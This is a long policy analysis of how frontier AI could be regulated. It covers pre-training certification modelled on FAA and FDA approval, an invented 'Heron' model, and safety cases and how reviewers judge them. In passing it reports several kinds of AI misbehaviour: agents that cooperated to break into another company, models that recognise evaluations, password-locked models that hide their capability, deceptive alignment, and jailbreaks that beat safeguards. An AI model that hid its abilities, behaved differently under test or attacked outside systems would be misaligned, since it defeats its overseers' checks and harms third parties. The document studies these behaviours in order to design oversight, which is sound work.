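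Knowledge of AI's possible harms has improved, but not enough to calculate risks as the FDA does. Doctors have studied liver damage from drugs for decades, and they know how to measure it and what it leads to. For AI, Carpenter and Ezell feared what they call the Lucretius problem, the mistake of assuming that the worst thing that has happened is the worst that can. Their example was that financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. Developers now broadly agree on some dangers to test for, such as help with biological weapons, and testers can study real behaviour in dozens of recorded incidents. Still, nobody was testing for cooperation between agents when it appeared in July. Models have also become better at recognising tests, so even the known harms may be harder to measure than in 2024.

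Phased trials make less sense when harm can spread beyond the participants. A small drug trial is fairly safe for the public because any side effects mostly stay with the volunteers. OpenAI's July tests had no volunteers, yet the agents broke into another company. An abandoned model is also still worth stealing, whereas few people would want to steal a failed drug. Carpenter and Ezell therefore asked whether a regulator should have to approve large training runs, some later modifications, or the data centres where developers train and store models. The case for requiring such approval is stronger after the events of 2026 than it was when they wrote.

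Testing is nearly as hard to observe, and by some measures harder. A drug trial involves hospitals, outside scientists and registration with the FDA, so a company would struggle to hide one. Carpenter and Ezell noted that a US executive order required developers of some powerful models to report certain test results to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Developers' transparency scores also fell in 2025, though partly because the index changed. Anthropic's regular risk reports are an improvement, but the company still decides most of what goes into them. US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, according to Carpenter and Ezell, who found no similar degree of oversight for AI developers.

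Large training runs are probably easier to detect than in 2024, because they need so many chips and so much electricity. Carpenter and Ezell suggested that the companies supplying the computing power could report them. Post-training is less visible, and outsiders can't easily see what a company's staff do with unreleased models. Sometimes the company doesn't know either, as Anthropic's late discovery of its January incident showed. A US regulator would also have limited power over developers abroad, such as DeepSeek in China, whose published models anyone can download. Carpenter and Ezell thought international agreement would matter much more for AI than for drugs.

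Carpenter and Ezell considered enforcement and the lack of well-defined measures of catastrophic risk the greatest obstacles, and suggested that governments start with lighter rules and learn from them. Drug regulation developed in that way. The US law of 1906 let the government remove bad drugs from the market but not block most new ones. In 1937 a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. Companies didn't have to prove that a drug worked until 1962. Europe began with weaker standards than the United States and later moved towards the American ones, so countries don't always compete by lowering their requirements. But the American system learned partly from disasters that were small enough to recover from, and Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that recovery might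 not be possible after the worst harms from AI.

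## What would certification that starts before training involve?

In *Certified Safe*, Salvador (2024) sets out a full procedure, based mainly on the FAA's approval of aircraft designs, for certifying the largest AI models. A company would need permission before it trained a model and again before anyone used it. Salvador places a hypothetical "Federal AI Administration" inside the US Department of Energy, but another agency could run the procedure in much the same way.

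Requiring approval before training is mainly a defence against model theft. Salvador would accept a regime that at first required approval only before release, and added approval before training once models became more tempting to steal.

### From compute report to deployment card

While a company is still planning a model, it consults the regulator informally and reports how much computing power it will use for pretraining and post-training combined. Projects above 10²⁶ operations enter the process, a threshold Salvador took from the 2023 US executive order on AI. No known model had passed it at the time. The regulator could also include a project just below the threshold or one with an unusual design.

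The company then applies for a training authorisation. The application has five parts:

- the model's design, its training data and the uses the company plans for it
- a timeline, with the number of operations for each stage of training
- estimates of the model's capability at a series of checkpoints, with a tolerance range for each and the reasoning behind it
- safety measures for the training period, strong enough for a model somewhat more capable than expected
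- the data centres the company will use, with evidence that they are secure enough for the model it expects to build

A board of the regulator's senior staff and independent experts checks the application. It examines the capability estimates most closely, because the safety and security measures depend on them. If the board can't verify the company's reasoning, it will probably reject the application.

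During training, inspectors check that the company is following the authorisation, and the board compares test results with the estimates. Meanwhile, the company and the regulator write the certification basis and a plan of tests to show that the model meets it. The FAA settles most of this before official test flights, but Salvador moved it into the training period to save time. The drawback is that a company starts spending before it knows every requirement. Standing federal rules would cover the common requirements, so only the special conditions for a model's new features would have to wait. For instance, if a model's checkpoints showed that it was likely to browse the web by itself soon, the regulator might require it to obey the files that websites use to tell automated visitors to keep out.

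Salvador wants each requirement to be specific enough to test, and the whole list to be complete enough that a model meeting it is ready for use. A public chatbot might have to stay below a certain rate of harmful answers on BBQ, the stereotype test. A model used by a few trusted employees could have fewer bias requirements.

Once training ends, the company runs the planned tests, using whatever tools and extra training future users could apply. It sends the regulator results as they arrive. The regulator has full access to the model, watches some tests and repeats a sample of them, without disclosing in advance which ones. If the model fails a requirement, the company can change the model and repeat a representative sample of the finished tests, or give up the planned use that made the requirement necessary.

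A successful applicant receives a deployment card listing the permitted uses. Every other use is illegal, including use by the company's own staff. A second document sets out the company's continuing duties, which are to retest the model as better tools appear, report incidents and near misses, tell the regulator about further safety training, and admit inspectors. The regulator can fine the company or suspend or revoke the certificate. Salvador saw no need for regular renewal because newer models overtake older ones so quickly.

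### An invented example

Suppose a company plans a model called Heron. The company, the model and all the figures are invented.

Training Heron will take 3 × 10²⁶ operations over 120 days. The application includes estimated scores on a 400-question test of laboratory troubleshooting, which the board treats as a rough sign of biological danger. The company thinks Heron could score as high as 60% by the end of training. The board approves safeguards and security suitable for a model scoring up to 65%.

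| Training completed | Original estimate | Allowed range | Result | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 28% | 22–34% | 30% | |
| 50% | 38% | 32–44% | 52% | |
| 75% | 46% | 39–53% | | 62% |
| 100% | 52% | 44–60% | | 70% |

At the halfway checkpoint, Heron scores 52%, eight points above the allowed range. Chance can shift the score on a 400-question test by about five points either way, so it is unlikely to explain the gap. Because a single checkpoint can mislead, the company also tests the ones just before and after, which score 51% and 53%.

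The company must now revise its later estimates and restore the board's confidence, either by predicting the next results correctly or by showing that the extra ability is no cause for concern. It doesn't have to explain why Heron learned faster than expected, which may be impossible. Its new final estimate of 70% exceeds what the approved safeguards cover.

The board therefore requires stronger security and safeguards. It also has to decide whether it would have authorised this run if the application had given a figure of 70%, and it can pause training if it would not have. Salvador would also allow a pause in extreme cases, such as a model that already matches the best in the world a third of the way through training and is still improving quickly.

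The board decides it would have authorised the run only with better security, which will take two weeks to install. It pauses training at the 75% mark. If Heron uses 50,000 chips at $2 an hour each, leaving them idle for two weeks costs about $34 million, though the company can recover some of that by using them for other work.

During the pause, the two sides add a special condition on biology safeguards to the certification basis. Heron finishes at 69% and meets every requirement except that one, because customers who train their own version can remove the safeguards. The company drops its customisation service instead of changing the model. The deployment card allows a chat app and a programming interface but forbids customers from training Heron further.

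A company risks a pause if it underestimates its model's capability, and pays for unnecessary security if it overestimates it. Heron's pause was expensive, so the company will probably estimate a little high next time, which is the safer mistake. It will also want wide tolerance ranges. Salvador would allow these for especially new designs, but those designs are also the most likely to produce surprises, so the board would have to insist on narrower ranges as training went on. The system works only if companies can predict capability reasonably well.

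### Earlier and rival proposals

If the government does nothing, a company can't train under Salvador's scheme, but it can under the legislation Amodei proposed in November 2026. Under Amodei's proposal, companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and the government could block either step if the risk to the public was unacceptable. According to the passages Lifland quotes, Amodei also wants independent evaluators inside each company, with roughly an employee's access. Officials would have less paperwork than under Salvador's scheme, since they would step in only when something worried them. But they would have to notice the danger and make their case while a training run was already costing the company money.

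Anderljung and colleagues proposed a looser framework in 2023 with three parts: a process for writing and updating safety standards, registration and reporting so that governments could see what developers were doing, and enforcement. A licence was one option for enforcement, and they left open whether it should cover development as well as release. They suggested that the most capable models might need a risk assessment before training, and that developers might have to avoid large jumps in capability from one generation to the next. Several of the 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, so the idea of checks before training had some support inside the industry from early on, although being listed as an author didn't mean endorsing every claim.

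The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) drew on interviews with 20 experts and on the FDA's oversight of the riskiest medical devices. It proposed that developers notify a regulator of large training runs and share information about them, but need approval only before putting a model on the market. The institute called market release "the most obvious point at which risks can proliferate". Existing agencies would also approve particular uses, such as those in medicine. Requiring approval only before release made sense in 2023, but it would have missed the OpenAI prototype behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Advance notice of the training run might at least have given a regulator a reason to visit OpenAI.

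Other proposals limit development without certifying anything. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want a coalition led by the United States and China to restrict the scale of training and ban dangerous research until development can go ahead safely. Because the parties wouldn't trust one another, much of the plan concerns verification. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would cap the share of a company's computing power that goes to making models more capable, and have an independent auditor check the figures. This rule is easier to apply because the auditor doesn't have to decide whether any model is safe, but buyers would learn nothing about a particular model from it.

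### Can anyone write the requirements yet?

Aircraft and commercial space launches must meet numerical safety requirements, but nobody can yet write similar ones for a model that must not help someone build a weapon. A twin-engine airliner, for example, must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% from a set point after take-off, and its emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The FAA limits the expected number of casualties from certain hazards to 0.0001 for commercial space launches.

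Salvador classes this objection as "deep", rather than "shallow" or "blurry", meaning that approval regulation could fail unless much more research is done. In response, Salvador proposes starting with broad principles and replacing them with precise rules as regulators gain experience. Two years later, Westover (2026) argued in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Westover expects that if the standard is vague and the pressure to continue is strong, companies will carry on much as before, but with a stamp of approval.

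Lifland and Westover both write for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. Lifland agrees that disputed judgments are unavoidable but still wants the government to be able to block a model, because otherwise companies would weigh risks to the public against benefits to themselves.

Westover's objection is much stronger against a release certificate than against a training authorisation. Before training, the board can check fairly concrete things, such as how strong an attacker the data centre can resist, whether monitoring software covers every test, and who has the authority to stop a run. OpenAI's monitoring wasn't running on the July tests, and an inspector could have found that out without a theory of what makes a model safe. The training authorisation could therefore be useful while the release requirements were still crude.

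Westover also objects that blocking deployment comes too late, like planning to brake only near the edge of a cliff. Requiring certification before training answers part of that objection, but a thief could still take the research ideas behind a model, which could help a rival build a dangerous model of its own.

Fixed requirements could also keep poor methods in use. Developers solve most benchmarks within a few years, so a company might have to keep passing a test that no longer provided much information. Salvador warns that very specific requirements can create a false sense of safety, and suggests that the regulator build up private tests and publish guidance it can update. Anderljung and colleagues also wanted standards that could change quickly. However, frequent changes would make early certification less attractive to manufacturers, because part of its appeal is knowing the requirements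 in advance.

### Compute becomes a weaker filter

Computing power is a convenient trigger because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. But better methods let developers reach the same performance with less. Salvador cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in August 2024 would take only about 9 × 10²⁴ by December 2026, and its developer would no longer have to apply.

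Chips are also getting cheaper, so more developers can afford to cross a fixed compute threshold. In a projection Salvador quotes, the cost of matching a 10²⁶-operation model of 2024 falls from more than $150 million to $1 million by 2028, and below $100,000 before 2030. A regulator would have to lower the threshold to keep catching dangerous models, but raise it to keep the workload manageable. Salvador calls this problem deep too, and suggests setting several tiers of requirements, from a short report to full certification, and letting the regulator move the thresholds.

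The expected workload already looks too low. Salvador assumed that a developer would release a new generation every one or two years, and therefore that few applications would be open at once. Anthropic alone released new models three times in ten weeks in autumn 2026. Some were closely related, and a regulator could perhaps handle those as one case, but it would need rules on how much testing could carry over from one model to the next.

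### Hidden training and undeclared use

Salvador considers secret training a shallow problem, because a run above the threshold needs a large data centre. His argument relied partly on the 2023 executive order, which required owners to report any computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. Running at a third of its maximum speed, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 35 days. The order is no longer in force, so a regulator would need new reporting powers. Cloud companies could also verify their customers' identities, which would make it harder to split a training run between providers.

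Undeclared use inside a company is much harder to detect. Staff could copy a model as soon as its supervised training ended and use it before the certification tests. A company could also show the regulator one model and put another into service. Researchers have trained "password-locked" models, which appear less capable until someone enters a password.

Salvador compares this with Volkswagen, which installed software in 11 million diesel cars to reduce emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. Regulators learned the truth in August 2015 from an employee who had disobeyed instructions. Salvador therefore wants protection and rewards for whistleblowers, along with technical checks that the certified model is the one in use. Evaluators working inside the company, as Amodei proposes, would probably see more than visiting inspectors. But Anthropic found one of its own incidents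 months late, so even an honest company may give a regulator an incomplete account.

### Costs, newcomers and open weights

Salvador doesn't estimate the cost of the whole process, but the size of existing regulators gives a rough idea. The FAA's aircraft certification service employs more than 1,400 people. The Ada Lovelace Institute points to Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, with revenue of £140 million and more than 1,000 staff, and its Office for Nuclear Regulation, with around £90 million and 700 staff. These budgets are modest compared with the cost of several frontier training runs. The FDA's 2024 budget for the safety of medical products was far larger, at $4.6 billion, but it covered tens of thousands of products. Companies paid slightly more than half of that through fees.

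A regulator may find it harder to hire staff than to get funding. Salvador cites a 2020 study in which only about 5% of people with AI doctorates worked in government. The regulator could bring in academics for individual projects, but it would still need enough experts of its own to recognize when a company's argument was weak.

Fixed certification costs favour large companies. A hypothetical $20 million cost would add 4% to a $500 million project and 40% to a $50 million one. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests lighter requirements for smaller companies with fewer users. Salvador calls the objection that fixed costs favour large companies shallow, replying that the compute threshold leaves most small firms out and that fees from large ones could subsidise newcomers. That seems too confident, because a fixed threshold will bring in smaller firms as training gets cheaper, and lowering it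 to catch more efficient models will bring in still more.

Certification would be harder for developers who publish their models' weights. Salvador wants testers to use whatever methods will be available to users, and people who download a model can retrain it to remove its safeguards. The developer would therefore have to show that the model was acceptably safe without those safeguards. A company that keeps its weights private can rely on filters, restrict customers and withdraw the model later. The heavier burden reflects a difference in risk, but it could make the most capable open-weight models almost impossible to certify, even if no law banned them. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants hosting sites such as Hugging Face to help remove harmful models. That would slow their spread but wouldn't reach copies people had already downloaded.

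### How much delay, and for whom?

The FDA's median review time for a new drug fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, even though it was approving more drugs. Either wait would be too long for AI companies, since a model would be out of date before the review ended. Salvador's scheme saves time by overlapping the planning with training and reviewing test results as they arrive, but he gives no estimate in weeks and calls delay a deep problem.

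Better figures exist for deliberate slowdowns. The AI Futures Project's writers have estimated the effect of several measures on the arrival of more powerful AI:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week postponement of one pretraining run | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| A 14-day wait before each new model helps with AI research | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks for automation of nearly all office work |
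| A 60–90-day wait of the same kind | About 2 months; 3.5–5 months |
| A 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | About a year for runaway progress driven by AI research |

The first three rows are medians from Lifland, and the last is a rough estimate by Larsen and Dean. Lifland's estimate for the 60–90-day wait assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's forecasting model and finds that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Because of the shared model, its agreement with Lifland that the effects are limited isn't independent confirmation. The estimates also depend on uncertain assumptions about how AI will speed up research.

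Anthropic's six-week delay has little effect because research continues during it. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, but even a one-week effect would be much smaller than the six-week delay. The waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply repeatedly. They still don't stop research, because a company can keep using its previous model, which Gould and Bostock describe as only slightly behind.

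A delay also gains more time when it applies to every company. Suppose company A would reach a dangerous capability in 40 weeks and company B in 42. If only A waits six weeks, B gets there first, and the capability arrives just two weeks later than it would have. If both have to wait, it arrives six weeks later. A also keeps its lead under a common rule, which removes much of the commercial reason to avoid waiting. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warned that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom. One company's restraint doesn't change those incentives for its rivals.

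A company acting alone can still make its own model safer. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to improve its security, the new model will be harder to steal, whatever competitors do. Training authorisation is likewise meant mainly to get safeguards in place before a risky run, so the number of days it adds to a forecast is a poor measure of its value.

A US rule wouldn't bind Chinese developers, who could use the time to catch up. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. The argument is plausible where Chinese developers depend heavily on American work, but much weaker for research they do themselves. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American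 lead, so it would probably require an agreement with China.

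## Can a safety argument be built up during development?

Nobody can yet write precise requirements for most of the dangers that matter in a general-purpose AI model, and a fixed list of tests soon goes out of date. A safety case puts more of the work on the developer, who explains why the system is safe enough for a particular use and supplies the evidence, instead of passing tests that a regulator chose in advance. The regulator then judges the explanation.

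### What goes into a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective defines what counts as safe enough, such as a chance below one in 10 million per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The argument breaks the claim that the system meets this objective into smaller claims that together imply it. Evidence supports the smallest claims. The scope defines the conditions under which the safety case holds, including who can use the system, which safeguards are running and for how long. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise.

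The maker of Heron, the invented model from the previous section, wants to claim that the model won't significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon when used through the chat app or the programming interface. Heron scored 69% on the test of laboratory troubleshooting, so the company can't easily argue that the model knows too little to help, and has to argue instead that its safeguards work.

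| Stage | Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Data selection | The company removed most text that teaches dangerous methods | Filter settings, a manual check of what the filter kept, small models trained with and without the filter |
| Pretraining | The company knows what Heron learned anyway, and nobody has stolen a copy | Checkpoint scores, security logs |
| Post-training | Heron refuses dangerous requests | Refusal rates, including under jailbreaks |
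| Release | Separate filters catch most of what Heron fails to refuse, and customers can't retrain it | Tests of the complete product, access settings, monitoring reports |

The company has to collect the evidence in the first two rows at the time, since it can't recover it from the finished model.

The argument matters as much as the evidence. Suppose Heron fails to refuse 5% of dangerous requests, and the separate filters miss 2% of the same requests. If the failures are unrelated, one dangerous request in 1,000 gets through. If the tricks that work on Heron also work on the filters, one in 50 could get through. The two test scores are the same either way, so the company must claim that the failures are independent and support that claim. Safety engineers would call a jailbreak that beat both safeguards a defeater, meaning a reason to doubt a step in the argument.

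The case also depends on its scope, so it would no longer hold if the company let customers retrain Heron after all. In the example Buhl and colleagues sketch, the developer must write a new case once better prompts and tools have improved the model by more than a year's expected progress, or once further training exceeds a set limit.

### From reactors to language models

Britain formally introduced safety cases for the nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). In other industries, companies mostly had to follow design rules, which gave them little reason to look for dangers the rules had missed. A series of accidents from the 1960s to the 1980s discredited that approach. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations in 1992, four years after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed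 167 people. Most practitioners think safety cases work, but Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence either way, and some critics say they give false assurance.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to AI that might cause a catastrophe. The developer first describes everything it plans to deploy, including the models, the surrounding software and the staff who review flagged answers. It lists the outcomes it must prevent and defends its assumptions about the setting, such as that outsiders can't steal the weights. It then divides the whole into smaller systems, assesses each one separately, and looks for harm that could arise when they interact. OpenAI's cooperating agents of July 2026 illustrate why this last step is necessary. The overall chance of catastrophe has to stay below a limit, such as 0.1%, over a stated period.

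Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument, and expect developers to move down this list as models become more powerful:

- **Inability:** the model couldn't cause a catastrophe even without restrictions.
- **Control:** the model might be able to, but the safeguards would stop it.
- **Trustworthiness:** the model could do it, but reliably won't.
- **Deference:** an AI adviser at least as credible as human experts judges the model safe.

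Inability arguments, which claim that a model cannot cause a disaster, are the easiest to support at present. Testers work out how someone could use the model to cause one, design harmless tasks that need the same skills, train the model to attempt them and show that it still fails. Clymer and colleagues rated 16 example safety arguments of various kinds for how practical they were, how much confidence they could give and whether they would work for very powerful systems, and none got full marks on all three.

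The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) started a research programme on safety cases in 2024. It began with "sketches", which are detailed arguments based on guesses about evidence that doesn't exist yet. Its researchers and their partners have since sketched cases about a model's inability to carry out serious cyberattacks, controls on a model that may be untrustworthy, and training models through debate. Another paper called *Safety Cases* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, 2025) argued that such cases could help companies show they had kept their public safety commitments. The institute's summary of that work, *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (Buhl, Hilton and colleagues), acknowledges that "we can't yet write full and correct safety cases". Among other things, researchers don't know how to word the top claim or how to measure confidence in an argument.

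Developers had taken up the idea by 2024, when Anthropic's plans for more capable models included "affirmative cases" and Google DeepMind listed a safety case checked by a red team among its safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework still requires a safety case, while Anthropic's now calls for a convincing argument that the risk is low.

### The safety engineers' objection

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. Engineers start a safety case when they start the design and keep it up to date until the product goes out of service. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made decisions that reduced the chance of harm, and testing it against bird strikes is only one of many checks. The argument in AI safety cases is mostly that a finished model is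 safe to release because the developer tested it and found no serious problem.

This weakens the original reason for using safety cases in AI. Clymer's and Buhl's groups both pointed to the long use of safety cases in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. If AI developers drop the methods those industries use, the industries' experience provides little evidence about whether safety cases will work for AI.

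Feakins and colleagues also object that *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) rests a claim that the model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack directly on evidence, with no argument to connect them. Clymer and colleagues recommended that regulators review a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside each safety case. But according to the York group, Britain's Ministry of Defence had considered risk cases and rejected them, and their inventors had meant them to replace safety cases. That history doesn't show that reviewing both is a bad idea, especially when the developer writes the safety case.

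The broader criticism by Feakins and colleagues is a little unfair to Buhl and colleagues, who said in 2024 that developers should sketch the safety argument during development, use it to choose safeguards and keep the evidence. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this but consider the discussion too brief. Their criticism applies better to Clymer and colleagues, who concentrated on deployment and said only that their method could be adapted to decisions about whether to continue training. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) likewise finds that new safety practices for frontier AI are often inconsistent with established risk management.

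A safety case that starts early can record why the developer accepted a risk. Safety engineers first try to remove a hazard, then to reduce it, and then someone must take responsibility for the risk that remains. Feakins and colleagues apply this to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A developer can't remove every dangerous fact from the training data, so it trains the model with human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. Some harmful answers still get through, so it also trains the model to reason about safety rules before answering. Human feedback can make a model more inclined to flatter its users, and the person responsible may decide to accept that. A release test might detect the flattery, but it wouldn't show that anyone had knowingly accepted it in exchange for fewer dangerous answers.

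The York group is less convincing on the worst risks. If a catastrophe would be infinitely bad, even a tiny chance of it seems unacceptable. The group suggests applying the British principle that a company must reduce risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. But any reduction in the chance of an infinite harm would be worth any cost, so the principle doesn't help until someone puts a limit on how bad the outcome could be.

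Someone also has to decide which harms belong in the safety case. Clymer and colleagues cover only catastrophes, meaning billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when it could do that much damage. Engineers would normally list the fault as a hazard first and then estimate how much harm it could do. A case built this way could also cover bias or psychological harm, which the companies' thresholds leave out.

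### A separate case for pretraining?

Hilton and colleagues suggest dividing the work into components, including a "pretraining safety case". Feakins and colleagues object that the stages of development affect one another, so a developer has to judge the system as a whole. Heron's maker might filter virology papers out of the training data and write a sound pretraining case on that basis. If it later gave Heron a search tool, the model could read the same papers online, and the product could be dangerous even though each component looked safe.

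The objection is right about a pretraining safety case that nobody revisits. But if a regulator must approve training before it starts, someone has to make an argument with the evidence available then. British nuclear operators write successive versions of the safety case, for example before construction and again before operation. Heron's maker could do the same. Before training, it would claim only that it could safely train and store a model scoring up to 65% on the biology test. When the halfway checkpoint scored well above the forecast, the company would have to revise the claim or improve its safeguards. The release version of the case would then add claims about users.

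### A worked case with the numbers left blank

Feakins and colleagues diagram the kind of safety argument they want. Its top claim is that a frontier AI system doesn't lead to catastrophic impact in its setting. Below it are two dangers, CBRN-related answers and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's goals while pursuing others. For each danger, the developer must show that it had sufficient controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

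For CBRN weapons, the safety argument starts before pretraining, with filtered data and a measured fall in harmful answers compared with earlier models. Post-training then limits the model's answers about dangerous material it still learned. At deployment, the developer adds written rules for the model, checks users' identities and restricts who can retrain it. Monitoring continues after release. For deceptive alignment, the evidence includes training that makes the model's written reasoning reflect more faithfully how it reached its answer, and a search of its internal workings for signs that it detected that it was being evaluated.

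All the results in the diagram are placeholders: filtering reduces harmful answers by "X%", and red-teamers need more than "X" hours to find a jailbreak. The diagram shows a developer which records to keep, but not what value of X would be good enough. At least one X might be hard to replace with a reassuring number, because the developer is supposed to show that the model recognised an evaluation in fewer than X% of examples, and GPT-6 Astra often showed signs of recognising evaluations.

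### Can anyone write or judge such a case?

A safety case made for one decision is easier to judge because the reviewer knows which system, setting and period it covers, but reviewing it is still slow. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case in which it argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, needed about four person-months for one round of review. Keeping up with Anthropic's releases in autumn 2026 at that pace would have taken about five people working full time, and they would have covered only one kind of danger.

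A safety case covering all of development would be even longer. But Barrett's team spent some of its time reconstructing information the developer could have supplied, such as a description of the system and an analysis of how it might cause harm. Early records would save that effort, and a reviewer who had followed the case from the start would need to read only the changes.

A harder objection to answer is that developers don't understand their own design decisions well enough. An engineer can calculate how a thicker fan blade will behave when a bird hits it. AI developers can say which data and rewards they used, but Buhl and colleagues point out that even developers lack a mechanistic understanding of their models. Unlike a fan blade, a model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. A record of careful design decisions could therefore be evidence mostly of the developers'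 good intentions rather than of the model's safety.

Developers can justify some decisions better than others. A developer can measure what a data filter does by training small models with and without it. It can explain fairly well why a locked-down data centre is harder to steal from, or why an agent without internet access is less likely to attack another company. It can't yet explain with the same confidence why a particular mix of rewards will produce an honest model. An early safety case can therefore be strong on security, access and monitoring, but the developer should state openly that the claims about the model's character are weak.

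### Arguing for safety or looking for danger

In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research argues that trying to write a safety case makes researchers worse at finding the truth, because it puts them in the position of defending a model. They would also be under pressure to make their company look good, and the company probably wouldn't stop even if they failed to write a convincing case.

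Greenblatt would rather have companies publish risk reports, which collect the best evidence for and against danger. A report would describe incidents, broken commitments, employees' views of the risk and questions the evidence can't settle. Outsiders without a financial interest would review it, or preferably write it. Anthropic's regular risk reports are closer to this than to a traditional safety case, although the company writes them itself.

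Greenblatt discusses the obvious objection that this gives up the burden of proof. When evidence is scarce, a company that has to show its model is safe has a reason to pause, but if others have to show that the model is dangerous, the company can seem free to continue. Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear the burden, but expects them to respond with bad safety cases, and doubts that pointing out the flaws would make anyone act. A developer could still include a safety case in the risk report, where others would criticise it. One commenter on the post doubted that renaming the document would make its authors any more candid.

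Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper engineering case already involves collecting evidence about risks throughout development, and that Greenblatt is therefore criticising badly done safety cases. This answers only half of the objection, because starting earlier gives researchers more chances to find a problem before they have a finished model to defend, but it doesn't make a company stop when they find one. A regulator with a veto could make it stop, though the veto would also give the company a stronger reason to make its case look good. Under either approach, it seems sensible to require the safety case to include the strongest evidence against the model.

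### Paper safety

Safety engineers use "paper safety" to describe a safety case that exists only to approve a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues trace the term to Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but Haddon-Cave found that the people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for 30 years. They treated the case as paperwork and missed the fire hazard.

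A reviewer can start by asking what a safety case is for. Barrett's team couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used its Gemini case to make a decision or had written it only as research. The case didn't define "severe harm", and it covered "internal deployment" without specifying whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. Barrett's team also wanted the case to include the conditions that would invalidate it, since it relied on the model lacking abilities, such as awareness of its situation, that developers are trying to improve.

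Next, the reviewer can try to refute the argument. Google DeepMind claimed that a model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and awareness of its situation to cause severe harm. Barrett's team looked for cases of severe harm that had needed no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. The team also cited a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. That loss falls short of the $1 billion the team had set as the financial threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike example is enough to put the claim in doubt.

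The reviewer should also compare the evidence with the exact claim it is meant to support. Barrett and colleagues found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top human-level stealth on the test tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it would lack it in real use. They praised Google DeepMind for publishing an unusually clear argument and said the gaps reflected the state of the field. Many companies give outsiders less to examine. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* notes that OpenAI reported its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. OpenAI didn't say how it had reached that conclusion or what result would have changed it.

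Doubts that disappear from a safety argument without explanation are another warning sign. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends that developers record why they dismissed each doubt, or "defeater", so that a reviewer can check the reasoning. It also warns that people can manipulate numerical confidence scores to make an argument look more rigorous than it is.

The dates and earlier drafts of a safety case also help show whether it influenced the design. A case built up during Heron's development would include a draft from before training, a revision after the surprising halfway score, and the security improvements that followed. If every document dated from the week before release, the case probably hadn't influenced the design.

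AI makes paper safety easier to produce, because a model can write a long and coherent safety case that nobody at the company understands. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues therefore propose testing the person who makes the safety decision, in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026). That person would have to explain the argument, reason from it, predict what the system will do, challenge weak points and revise the conclusion when the facts change. They would also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters. Heron's chief executive, for instance, might have to say which jailbreak results would have stopped the release. The researchers designed such tests for a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent, but they haven't yet tried them on anyone.

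## What can be predicted or made safe during training?

Checking a model early is worthwhile only if someone can test claims about the model before it is finished. Some claims are forecasts, such as the model's score on a biology test. Others concern steps the developer has taken, such as removing dangerous text from the training data. Developers can predict a model's average error very accurately, but they are worse at predicting particular abilities, and dangerous abilities are among the hardest to predict.

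### Scaling laws

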